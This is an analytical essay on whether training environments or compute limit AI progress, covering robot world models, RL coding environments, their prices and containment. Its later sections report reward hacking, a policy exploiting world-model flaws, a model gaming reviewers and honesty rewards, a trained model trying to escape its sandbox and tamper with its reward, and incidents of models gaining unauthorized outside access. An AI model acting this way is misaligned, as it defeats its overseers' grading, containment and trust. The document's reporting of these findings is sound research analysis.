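Wu, Escontrela and colleagues tried Dreamer on physical robots in *DayDreamer* (2022). A four-legged robot learned to roll off its back, stand up and walk in about an hour, without a simulator. Data from its movements trained the world model while the policy trained inside that model, and the robot kept trying out the improved policy. When the researchers started pushing the robot, it learned within ten minutes to withstand the pushes or get back up.

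The policy worked outside the model, but the model had to describe only one robot in one place. The robot's next movements also exposed any serious mistake in the model.

V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, is a more general model. It first learned from over a million hours of video, then learned to predict the effects of a robot arm's movements from less than 62 hours of recordings in the DROID robot dataset. It predicts compressed descriptions rather than images. A person gives the system a picture of the desired result. The system tests many possible sequences of movements in the model, carries out the first step of the most promising one, observes the result and plans again.

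Meta used a model trained mostly on video to guide real robot arms in two laboratories, without collecting any training data there. The model was trained on a small fraction of the robot data that the largest policies use. The arms picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts, although planning took about 16 seconds per movement and picking and placing also required pictures of intermediate steps.

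### Minecraft from recordings

Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing Minecraft, including their mouse and keyboard actions. Hafner and colleagues tested it in the real game, in 1,000 new worlds for an hour each. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of attempts, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to find a diamond.

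Getting a diamond takes a long chain of correct steps, so even a 0.7% success rate is strong evidence that some of what the policy learned inside the model worked outside it. Practice in the model also produced better results than copying people alone, especially on the hardest steps. A policy built on Gemma 3, a Google model pretrained on text and images, made an iron pickaxe in only 11% of attempts.

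The recordings Dreamer 4 learned from amount to 106 days of play. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes how DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds by playing the real game. Every run succeeded within 100 million steps, or about 58 days at the game's 20 steps a second, although DreamerV3 used simpler controls. Dreamer 4 therefore didn't need less experience overall, but it got that experience from people who already knew how to play. This difference matters most for machines that could damage themselves or their surroundings while learning.

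### Worlds made to order

Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, generates a world from a written description. A person or an AI agent can move through it in real time, at 24 frames a second. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report in *Genie 3* that these worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes and that details can persist for about a minute after they go out of view.

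DeepMind placed its SIMA agent in several of these worlds and gave it goals to reach. The announcement describes this as a check that Genie 3 could support future training, but doesn't report any test of whether practice in these worlds improved an agent's performance elsewhere. Parker-Holder and Fruchter acknowledge that agents can take only a limited range of actions, that the model has trouble simulating interactions between several agents, and that it can't reproduce real places exactly. According to heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, Google later announced an extension based on real locations from Street View, and the researchers' main interests include robotics and simulating disasters.

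NVIDIA's Cosmos models are aimed more directly at robots and cars. DreamDojo, which builds on Cosmos, learned from 44,000 hours of first-person human video before training on a specific robot. The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training* reports that DreamDojo runs at ten frames a second and stays stable for over a minute. Developers can use it to test policies and plan movements, but the article gives no success rates on a physical robot.

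In November 2026 NVIDIA released four new versions of its Cosmos 3 model for interactive simulation. *Cosmos 3 splits physics simulation from rendering* (O'Shei, 2026) describes two of them. One predicts video directly from 59 joint values of a two-armed robot. The other leaves contacts and distances to an ordinary physics simulator and generates only realistic camera images. O'Shei considers the second far more reliable for checking robot policies, and says that transfer to physical hardware is the real test of both.

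NVIDIA also uses Cosmos as the starting point for a policy. GR00T 2, announced the same month, is a "world action model", which predicts both the robot's motions and how the scene will change. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* argues that a network learns how a towel folds or where a dropped object lands by being trained to predict video, but not by being trained to describe images.

*Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports that GR00T 2 completed 40 of 50 tasks at least once without demonstrations of those tasks. It averaged 71% success with one demonstration per task and 95% with five. These company figures mainly support prediction as a form of pretraining. They are weak evidence on whether a policy can practise inside Cosmos, since GR00T 2 also learned from robot recordings and 100,000 hours of human video.

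NVIDIA still promotes physics simulators for robots to practice in. Docca describes a company that is training GR00T 2 to swap Ethernet cables in a simulation built with Isaac Lab and Newton. AI agents set up and calibrate the scenes.

### How errors grow

A world model's prediction becomes part of the input for its next prediction, so a small mistake can lead to larger ones. Suppose that each predicted second has a 1% chance of a serious error that never corrects itself. The chance of avoiding such errors would be about 90% over ten seconds and 55% over a minute. Over the 20 minutes a person needs to find a diamond, it would be about 1 in 170,000.

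Dreamer limits the buildup of errors by predicting only short stretches from real starting points and using the value network to estimate the rewards that would follow. Hafner and colleagues also add a little noise to the earlier frames so that the model learns to handle errors in its own predictions. For a similar reason, NVIDIA trains its interactive models partly on sequences those models generated.

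These methods help but don't solve the problem. A person who tried 16 tasks inside Dreamer 4's model of Minecraft, such as building a wall or riding a boat, could complete 14 of them, compared with five in the best earlier model tested. The earlier model often filled in large structures after the player had placed only a few blocks. But Dreamer 4's model has only the last 9.6 seconds of play as context, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason.

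### How policies exploit the model

Training searches for actions with high predicted rewards, so it also finds actions whose rewards the model overestimates. Suppose that 100 plans are all worth exactly 1, but the model's estimates are typically off by about 0.5 in either direction. The highest estimate will usually be about 2.25. Searching through more plans makes this worse because it turns up larger errors.

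Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 paper describes an extreme case of an agent exploiting flaws in its world model. The agent had to dodge fireballs in a version of the game Doom, and it practised entirely inside the model. With the model's randomness set low, the agent found ways of moving that prevented fireballs from appearing. It survived about 2,100 steps in the model but only about 190 in the real game, slightly fewer than an agent moving at random. Making the model's predictions more random stopped these tricks from working, and an agent trained in that version survived about 1,100 steps in the real game.

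A policy can exploit errors in a learned model just as it can reward hack in a faulty physics simulator, but the learned model can be harder to repair. An engineer can often find and correct a wrong friction value, while a learned model's mistakes are spread across millions or billions of weights. Dreamer 4 discourages this exploitation by penalizing the policy for straying too far from human behaviour, but the penalty also makes it harder to discover a good strategy that no person used.

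The choice of recordings also affects what a world model learns. Hafner and colleagues gave the policy extra examples of successful play but trained the world model's predictions on an ordinary sample of recordings. If the model had also trained on the extra successes, it could have learned that attempts usually succeed.

### Gaps in the recordings

A world model can also fail in situations its recordings don't cover. Wang, Chou and colleagues, in *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation*, present a learned simulator for two-armed robots that produces more than 50 frames a second and can include touch signals. They warn that cloth will look strange if users move the arms into areas the training data doesn't cover.

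Physics simulators have errors too, but Newton's second law applies just as well to an arm position nobody has recorded. A learned model may extrapolate correctly to such a position, but there is no guarantee. This is a particular problem for rare accidents, which developers most want to simulate because recordings of them are scarce. The Decoder's *Nvidia bets big on physical AI at GTC Taipei* says Cosmos 3 can generate video of near-misses and other unusual events. A robot or car should learn from such a video only if the predicted motion is right, and a realistic picture doesn't prove that it is.

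Experiments in Minecraft offer some evidence that a world model does not need recorded actions from every environment, as long as it has video of each. Hafner and colleagues trained a model on video from all three of the game's dimensions, but gave it the players' actions only for the main one. In the other two, it still achieved about three quarters of the gain in prediction accuracy that a full set of actions would have brought. A model trained without video of those two dimensions made poor predictions there.

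### Does the shortage disappear or move?

Google DeepMind (2024) introduced Genie 2, the predecessor of Genie 3, as a source of "unlimited diverse training environments". Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at NVIDIA, calls the approach "Simulation 2.0" because it doesn't require people to build objects or write physics by hand. On this view, the shortage of environments will disappear as video models improve. A language model could similarly imitate software by predicting what a program would do next.

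The experiment with Minecraft actions is probably the best evidence for this view. With all 2,541 hours of video but actions for only 100 of them, the model achieved 85% of the possible gain on one measure of image accuracy and all of it on another. If robots are similar, a developer could learn most of a world model from ordinary video and record a modest amount of action data for each new robot body. V-JEPA 2 did roughly this. But a model that predicts images accurately doesn't necessarily produce a successful policy, and a robot's hand can move in far more ways than a Minecraft player's controls allow.

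Learned world models arguably just shift the shortage from simulators to data and chips. A developer who no longer needs to build a kitchen in a simulator still needs varied video of kitchens, recordings that connect actions to outcomes, and chips. NVIDIA trained Cosmos 3 on 348 million videos and 8 million action samples. According to NVIDIA's *Scale Synthetic Data and Physical AI Reasoning*, an earlier Cosmos model became up to ten times more accurate after training on a customer's own data, so even a general model benefits greatly from local recordings.

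Learned world models also need many chips. Hafner and colleagues trained theirs on 256 to 1,024 of Google's AI chips. The finished Minecraft model runs at about 21 frames a second on one high-end GPU, roughly the speed of the game. The physics simulator used to train the ANYmal robot to walk, also running on one GPU, produced experience about 2,500 times faster than a real robot. Generating many imagined sequences at once would narrow the gap, but learned video will probably still need much more computation than simple physics.

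A generated world also lacks a grader. Genie 3 simulates the consequences of an agent's actions without any information about the agent's goal, so something else has to judge whether the agent succeeded. Dreamer 4 learned its rewards from events that the dataset's makers had labelled. For a task like tidying a room, a person or another model would have to judge success, and a policy could exploit mistakes in those judgments too.

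Learned models seem to move the shortage from simulators to video and computing power, but that can still make it much smaller. Video is plentiful, and companies can buy chips faster than they can build thousands of detailed simulated kitchens by hand. That makes learned models promising for navigation and for simple handling of familiar objects, where cameras capture most of what matters. They help less with delicate work, because most video contains no record of force or touch, and a model trained on it has to estimate the same contacts that physics simulators get wrong.

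## What limits the training environments of language-model agents?

Agents that work with software can practise on real programs, so nobody has to simulate contact physics, such as how a tomato deforms. An automatic test can often check whether the agent succeeded. Developers are short of tasks that are the right difficulty and have graders the model can't fool. Since the summer of 2026, they have also had to work harder to keep agents away from outside systems during practice.

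### One coding task from start to finish

A typical task for a coding agent begins with a repository, the collection of files that make up a program, saved at a moment when some of its tests fail. As Barber and Denain describe it, the developer adds an instruction to fix the bug and a grader that runs the tests. One round of training could go as follows:

1. The training program makes eight identical copies of the repository and isolates them from one another.
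2. In each copy, the model reads the instruction, for example that the calendar crashes on 29 February. It opens files, edits the code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again.
3. When the model stops, the grader runs the tests. The attempt scores 1 if the failing tests now pass and nothing else has broken, and 0 otherwise.
4. The learning algorithm subtracts the group's average score from the score of each attempt. It then makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

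If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. GRPO is a popular algorithm of this kind. In its basic form, it gives the same credit to every action in a successful attempt, including detours that didn't help, so it needs many attempts and many tasks to separate skill from luck. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks, as Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science*.

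### Why some tasks teach nothing

Each attempt at a task counts as its score minus the average score of the eight attempts. If all eight fail, each counts as 0 − 0 = 0, and if all eight succeed, each counts as 1 − 1 = 0. In both cases the network learns nothing from the task, although the attempts used as much computing as any others.

*Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* (Zhang, 2026) measures the learning signal by the variance of the score, p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of success. The algorithm learns by comparing successes with failures within a group of attempts, so the last two columns below give the chance that a group contains at least one of each.

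| Pass rate p | p(1 − p) | Usable group of 8 | Usable group of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 0.02 | 15% | 73% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Several people told Barber and Denain that they want a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If the model attempts a task in groups of eight and its pass rate is 2%, all eight attempts would fail 85% of the time, leaving the model nothing to learn from. A task that the model never solves may also be impossible, and the supplier can rule that out only by having a person solve it without seeing the answer.

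A model that fails almost every task can first learn by imitating a stronger model's successful attempts. Zhang recommends stopping the imitation as soon as the model occasionally succeeds, because too much makes it less likely to try new approaches.

Tasks also become less useful for training as the model improves. One person suggested to Barber and Denain that a developer might discard a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Jerry Wu, who runs Halluminate, a San Francisco company that sells environments, says they must become twice as difficult every six to eight months to keep improving the leading models, according to Inc. Russia. Wu benefits if customers believe this, but the arithmetic of pass rates supports his general point that tasks must get harder. The software stays useful for longer. Kourabi and Patel say developers reuse copied websites to train later models,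 and a supplier can write harder tasks for the same copy.

### What environments cost

Barber and Denain published these prices around the start of 2026. The figure for websites comes from SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Kourabi and Patel work.

| Purchase | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Good copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
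| Exclusive use | Four to five times the ordinary price |

OpenAI has bought hundreds of copied websites, according to Kourabi and Patel. Three hundred of them would cost about $6 million, which is a small amount for a company of that size. Tasks cost more in total, since 25,000 at $1,000 each would come to $25 million.

Estimates of Anthropic's total spending on environments differ widely. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* puts Anthropic's annual spending with suppliers of coding and computer-use environments in the tens of millions of dollars, and projects that spending will grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even fivefold growth from $50 million would reach only $250 million. The two figures may cover different things, and the larger was a plan.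 Wing invests in this market and would gain from overstating its size, so its low estimate is fairly believable.

Newer figures suggest rapid growth. Wu told Inc. Russia that Halluminate, a nine-person company specializing in financial work, earns over $50 million a year, a figure extrapolated from one quarter. At $2,000 per task, that would be 25,000 tasks a year. Nine people could hardly write that many, so the company probably charges more, relies on outside experts or sells the same tasks to several customers. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* estimates that American companies sell about half a billion dollars' worth of data to Chinese AI developers, though environments make up only part of this.

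Investors are also funding new suppliers. Bespoke Labs raised $40 million in July 2026 from Wing and others, as Dina (2026) reports in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*. Plato, which builds simulated workplaces, raised $16 million in October, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*. In January, Kourabi and Patel had counted more than 35 suppliers, most with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Anthropic bought from over a dozen of them, probably to encourage competition and lower prices.

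### Why more money doesn't easily buy quality

The suppliers Barber and Denain interviewed said that finding experts is easier than managing them. Someone has to check the experts' work and make sure they don't use a language model to do it. One founder said the company could earn more if it could make more tasks without lowering their quality. A researcher complained that many suppliers use AI to produce buggy copies of websites that are useless for training. A bad task also wastes the computing used on it, which can cost more than the task itself.

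ChinaTalk reports that Chinese developers avoid this waste by choosing the same environments that Anthropic and OpenAI have bought, because those have already proved useful. If so, part of an environment's value is the knowledge that it works, and a second buyer gets that knowledge almost for free.

Barber and Denain heard about reward hacking more than any other quality problem. A coding agent might find the solution online, or search the repository's history for a later version that contains the fix. The tests then pass, so training rewards the cheating and makes it more likely. Suppliers need many rounds of testing to find such loopholes, even though models had become less inclined to exploit them over the previous year.

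Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the best figures on faulty environments. By the spring of 2026 the company was making environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt its system for reviewing them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and incorrect settings, and returned them to use only after repairing them. The true share of faulty environments may have been higher, because the checks missed some flaws and reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed automatic warnings.

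Unwanted behavior learned in one environment can also spread to others. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model. The model had learned from some tasks that a reviewer would read its work, and had started leaving notes for "the reviewer" in tasks that never mentioned one. It had also learned to collect a reward meant for honesty by adding more and more disclaimers.

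Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 of its own environments that allowed reward hacking, to find out how far this can go. The researchers then tested the model in scenarios where another language model simulated the results of its actions. The trained model tried to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other simulated systems, and it would also tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did nothing as severe in the cybersecurity simulations.

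The comparison with the earlier version of the same model is good evidence that reward hacking can cause wider misbehaviour. However, every environment in the experiment was faulty, so it doesn't measure how much harm a few bad environments do among many good ones. Anthropic suspects that leftover flaws contributed to its real incidents that summer, but doesn't claim they were the only cause.

### Why mathematics and code came first

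A mathematics problem hardly needs an environment, since a program can compare the final answer with the correct one. Code often comes with tests that programmers have already written. Barber and Denain's sources say these two domains have the most training tasks. But demand for mathematics tasks may be falling, partly because practice on them improves other skills less.

Office software is harder to supply but often easy to grade. In Zhang's example, a customer wants to return something to a shop. The agent looks up the order, applies the shop's written policy and issues a refund, and the grader checks whether the shop's database ends up as it should. But the agent also has to give the customer the right information, and the grader can't check that from the database.

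Tasks that depend on judgement are easy to write but hard to grade. Anyone can ask an agent to explain why a website failed last night, but deciding which explanation is better takes expertise. People can't grade every attempt, because one pass through 1,000 tasks, with 64 attempts at each and ten minutes per attempt, would take them more than 10,000 hours. Suppliers therefore pay experts to write a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain, and another language model applies it. ChinaTalk suggests that a supplier might hire management consultants to write rubrics for slide presentations.

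A model used to grade an agent's work can judge it wrongly. R2E-Gym, a 2025 project on coding agents, found that when model graders read the work without running the code, the agent's style of reasoning influenced their judgments more than whether the fix was correct.

Agents succeed less often on long projects, which gives them fewer chances to learn. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from errors has a 0.6% chance of completing 100 steps, well below the minimum pass rate that developers want. At 99% per step, the chance rises to 37%. Long attempts also slow training. If each attempt takes a day, 64 copies can finish 64 attempts in a day, but 200 successive updates would still take 200 days. Dividing the project into stages would help, but each stage would need its own grader.

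Training an agent to work with people requires simulated people, usually played by another language model. If the simulated customer gives the wrong order number, even a good agent can fail. AutoForge, another system that Zhang describes, excludes attempts that failed because the simulated user misbehaved.

Suppliers are now building environments for this kind of work. WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces* summarizes a December 2026 report in *The Atlantic* about Cirrus Sleep, an imaginary pillow manufacturer that the data company Turing created. Cirrus Sleep has financial records, internal emails, performance reviews and office gossip. Another environment contains a made-up wrongful-death lawsuit with more than 100 documents. Former lawyers, bankers and consultants help invent such cases, so they cost more to produce than a bug in a repository.

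In August 2026 Halluminate published a test of 88 tasks based on real company acquisitions, and seven leading models attempted it. One task required the model to revise a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and the minutes of four meetings, in which the terms of the deal kept changing. According to Inc. Russia, the best model averaged 51%. If models passed similar training tasks about half the time, they could learn a lot from those tasks, so the main difficulty would be producing enough of them.

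Companies that own popular software can also limit the environments available to others. Google can train its models on its own Docs and Sheets, and Kourabi and Patel say the company has made it harder for others to gather the data needed to copy products such as Gmail.

### Can software write the environments?

Most automatic methods for making coding tasks start from repairs that programmers have already made. SWE-rebench, which Kourabi and Patel describe, began with about 450,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 30,000 GitHub repositories. It kept those that had been accepted, clearly described a problem and came with tests. A language model then worked out how to install each program. SWE-rebench then ran the tests before and after the original repair, and kept a task only if the repair made the failing tests pass without breaking others. This left 21,336 tasks, just under 5%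 of the pull requests.

SWE-smith gets more tasks from each repository by adding bugs to working code. It might ask a language model to add a subtle error, or it might remove a loop from a function. It keeps the bug if at least one test then fails. Zhang says it can make hundreds of bugs per repository. SWE-smith also found that a task's difficulty rating helped predict whether an agent could solve it, but not how much training on it would help.

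R2E-Gym started from real bug fixes and had a language model write the description of each bug. Its developers then trained models to imitate a teacher model's successful attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of coding tasks selected by people, a model scored 34.4% when the attempts included the teacher's reasoning and 30.4% when they didn't. The choice of what to record can therefore affect performance even when the training environments stay the same. A version that chose among several attempts scored above 50%.

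Other systems generate whole applications. Agent World Model, from 2026, uses a language model to invent a scenario, design a database for it and write the tools that an agent will use. When the code fails to run, the model gets the error message and tries again. Zhang reports that the system produced 1,000 environments, with an average of about 1.1 attempts for each. The environments store every change in a real database, so an order that an agent deletes does not reappear later.

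Agent-World builds databases and tools from material on the web. The agent's average score across four domains roughly doubled as the number of training environments rose from zero to a few hundred, then levelled off. After each round of training, Agent-World also identifies the agent's weakest areas and generates new tasks for them, which raised scores further. Targeted tasks may therefore help more than a larger number of general ones.

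A language model can also imitate software instead of writing it. In GenEnv (2025), a language model simulates the environment and learns alongside the agent. The simulator gets the highest reward for tasks that the agent solves about half the time. This keeps the tasks at the right difficulty without anyone having to write new ones. But like other learned world models, the simulator may predict something that the real program would never do, a mistake that running real code avoids.

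Training on automatically generated tasks often improves performance on similar tasks more than on outside tests. *Endless Terminals* (2026) generated tasks for agents that type commands into a computer, then discarded about half because a leading model failed them in all 16 attempts. According to Zhang, agents improved a great deal on held-back tasks from the same generator, but small models improved little on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a human-made set of tasks, unless they had first learned the basics by imitation.

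The agents in DeepMind's XLand had a similar limitation, since they generalized only across the kinds of worlds that a program could generate. Language models can generate much more varied tasks, but the results from Agent-World suggest that this variety is also limited. Even a good score on an outside test may be misleading if some generated tasks closely resemble the test, and Zhang says developers rarely check for this carefully.

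### Keeping practising agents contained

Environments for capable agents must also keep them from affecting real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to outside computers during security tests run with a third party. Both companies said their training environments were a source of the problem, according to Fortune (2026), and both paused some training.

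| Company | Period in 2026 | What it paused | Later status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Several weeks in summer | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Most RL had resumed by August 31, but some environments still awaited review or better monitoring |
| OpenAI | Two weeks in summer, announced August 18 | RL on its latest models intended for release | Resumed with stronger isolation and monitoring |
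| OpenAI | 11 days, ending October 1 | Training of its most capable models | Resumed without internet access |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's first pause. When OpenAI published that post, a significant number of other jobs involving its new Astra model were still waiting for more secure systems. Its largest planned RL run was instead on hold because the company first wanted to use smaller training runs and tests to check its safeguards and gather more evidence that its models behave as intended. The second pause followed an incident during training in which a research model gained limited internet access. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*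 (2026) gives the date when training resumed.

Two other delays at Anthropic had different causes and are not evidence of a shortage of environments. The company postponed pretraining of a new model to protect it from theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that on November 30 the company announced a further delay of at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

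OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, which is short compared with the years that robotics may need to collect its data. The continuing need for computing to keep training secure may matter more. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the model activity it watches. It has also used a great deal of computing to run agents that search its training systems for weaknesses, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

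Checking that a task can be solved saves computing and can make an agent safer and easier to contain. Anthropic asks its testing partners to confirm that every security exercise has a solution, because an agent facing an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around its limits. The company also says that training environments an agent can complete only by cheating contribute disproportionately to bad behaviour.

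An agent that trains without internet access can't practise on live websites, where prices change and pages break unexpectedly. Developers need copies of these sites and have to keep updating them as the originals change, so stricter containment increases the demand for environments that are already expensive to build well.

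## Will the next advance wait for environments or for chips?

Whether environments or chips hold back progress depends on how much a developer gains from more of one while the other stays the same. Prices alone can't answer this, because training requires both. A model has to attempt a task many times to learn from it, and those attempts run on chips. An environment that is expensive to build may still cost far less than the chips that train a model in it.

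### The computing behind a single task

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated how much computing a developer would soon use to train on one task. They run Mechanize, a company that builds environments for coding agents. In August 2025, an attempt at a hard training task produced about 100,000 tokens in their experience, and they expected 500,000 within a year:

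500,000 tokens × $15 per million × 64 attempts × 5 uses = $2,400

The $15 was the price of output from xAI's Grok 4 model. At that price, one attempt at a task costs $7.50. DeepSeek made 64 attempts at each task when it trained its R1 model, and a run with that many attempts costs $480 per task. The five uses are an assumption about how many research and production runs would include the same task.

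Erdil and colleagues argue that when a task uses this much computing, it makes little sense to save money on the task itself. Suppose a carelessly built task wastes 40% of the computing and a carefully built one wastes 10%. If the computing costs $2,400, the careful version saves $720, which justifies paying an extra $500 for it. If the computing costs $240, it saves only $72. They predicted that within about a year developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models, and would rely less on automatically generated tasks and low-paid contractors.

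The argument supports paying for quality, but it doesn't show that developers should spend as much on tasks as on computing. A $100 task that wastes no computing is a bargain however much the computing costs. Mechanize also sells the kind of task its founders expect developers to pay more for.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed with the direction of the forecast but thought it overstated average spending per environment by perhaps a factor of ten or more. He pointed out that developers also train on many smaller tasks, which need fewer tokens, and that they pay less for computing than their customers do. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (Redwood Research, 2025), he estimates that the computing for a hard coding task costs $10 to $1,000, assuming 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each.

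Whether to use the price or the cost depends on what else a developer could do with its chips. Erdil and colleagues use the price because the developer could have sold the same computing to customers, which is reasonable if customers are waiting. Anthropic says in its IPO prospectus that demand exceeds its available computing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. A developer with spare chips would count only the cost of running them. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion, almost seven times the $2.38 billion it spent on serving customers. At that ratio, the $2,400 would fall to about $350.

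A commenter on the Redwood Research post thinks Greenblatt's figure is 10 to 100 times too low, because a developer might want 100 rounds of training with 100 attempts in each, or 10,000 attempts in total. But a round normally mixes many tasks, so only some of those attempts would be at any one task.

A few months after the forecast, Barber and Denain reported typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task. Mechanize's figure was therefore too high for an ordinary task at that point, but not for the most complex coding tasks.

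### What ten times as many chips would buy

Economists use production functions to describe how inputs combine. A common one, with equal weight on both inputs, is

Y = (½C^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

C is computing, E is the supply of good environments and Y is the resulting ability of the model. All three equal 1 at the start. The exponent ρ is 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

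Y = 2 ÷ (1/C + 1/E)

Ten times the computing with the same environments gives 2 ÷ (0.1 + 1), or about 1.8 times the output. Even unlimited computing would only double the output. If σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of C × E, and ten times the computing gives about 3.2 times the output.

| Computing, with environments fixed | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
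| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

If σ is 0.5, a developer that already has ten times the computing power would raise its output only from 1.8 to 1.98 with another tenfold increase. Doubling its environments instead would raise output to 3.3.

The true elasticity and weights are unknown. Ability also has no natural unit, so "twice the output" could mean solving twice as many tasks or solving tasks that are twice as long. The elasticity probably also differs a good deal between kinds of environment.

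Output in this formula levels off when environments increase and computing stays fixed. The Agent-World experiment increased only the number of environments, so although its scores levelled off after a few hundred, developers may still need more.

Computing can stretch a small supply of tasks. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) describes one stage in training Qwen that used fewer than 4,000 questions with answers. Each question had to be new to the model and as hard as possible while still within its ability, and the set had to cover many subjects. The developers used computing to find these questions, through extensive filtering and many trial runs of the model, but they still needed good questions to select from. A later stage covered more than 20 domains, but the developers didn't publish the number of examples.

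### A small part of the budget

Environments take a small share of the money. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports that computing and infrastructure made up more than half of Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts its computing costs at $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026. Combined with the half-year total from Tom's Hardware, this implies that Anthropic's computing bill rose by about two thirds in one quarter.

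| Spending | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all computing and infrastructure | 2025 | $7.33 billion |
| Anthropic, all computing and infrastructure | First half of 2026 | $8.95 billion |
| Part of that for training, research and internal use | First half of 2026 | At least $5.93 billion, by Tom's Hardware's estimate |
| OpenAI, computing for research and development | 2026 | About $19 billion, projected |
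| Anthropic, environments | Year from September 2025 | Over $1 billion, discussed |

The OpenAI projection comes from Barber and Denain, who conclude that spending on computing will far exceed spending on environments. If Anthropic did spend $1 billion on environments, that would be equal to about 8% of its spending on research computing at the early 2026 rate. If it spent $250 million, the upper end of what Wing's figures suggest, that would be equal to about 2%.

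An input can be scarce even if it accounts for a small share of spending. Yeast costs a bakery very little, but a bakery without any can't make ordinary bread. A small share shows that a company has enough environments only if it can buy as much of each input as it likes at a steady price. It would then keep buying environments until another dollar spent on them helped no more than another dollar spent on chips.

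Suppliers of environments can't expand in that way, because they struggle to make more tasks without lowering the quality. Greenblatt expected spending on environments to be about a tenth of spending on computing for RL, partly because companies already have an industrial process for buying chips and can't scale up environments as quickly. On his account, the small share partly reflects a shortage of environments. In the production function with σ at 0.5, a developer with ten times the computing and the original environments would gain about 0.9% from 1% more environments, but only 0.1% from 1% more computing. This could be true even if the developer spent very little on environments.

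The price of good tasks is better evidence of a shortage than total spending on them. Developers that badly needed good tasks would bid up the price, so spending would rise even if the number of good tasks didn't. If prices stayed flat for several years while developers had money to spend, a serious shortage would be unlikely.

The chip market has shortages too. Anthropic links its recent rise in revenue per dollar of computing to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier, and says that computing bought at short notice usually costs more. Its commitments now total $895 billion through 2045, according to Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic’s S-1*, an investment newsletter's summary of an amended filing from November 2026. By comparison, contracts for environments are often worth six or seven figures a quarter. A developer can order chips years ahead because it can use them for whatever it trains next,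 but it can't order tasks that early because it doesn't yet know which ones will be difficult for its future model.

### Which environments can chips produce?

More chips would relieve a shortage of environments wherever a program can generate both the practice and the score.

| Practice | What chips can supply | What has to come from elsewhere | Can chips produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated walking | Terrain, motion and scores | Measurements of the motors | Largely |
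| Generated coding tasks | Bugs, descriptions and test runs | Existing programs, and checks for loopholes | Largely |
| Copies of office software | Much of the code and sample data | Knowledge of how people do the work | Partly |
| Handling delicate objects | Rough practice | Physical trials, with a sense of touch | Not yet |
| Long real-world projects | Planning and predictions | The outcome, when it arrives | Not yet |
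| Work that experts judge | Repeated use of written criteria | The criteria, and checks on their use | Not yet |

"Chips" here includes ordinary processors. Patel and AJ say that most environments for language models run on servers without GPUs, and that a slow environment can leave the more expensive chips idle.

Automatically generated coding tasks still depend on code that people wrote. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers are acquiring defunct start-ups for their private repositories, which can be turned into new environments. If so, automatic generation has made unused repositories more valuable, since a developer can now get hundreds of tasks from each one.

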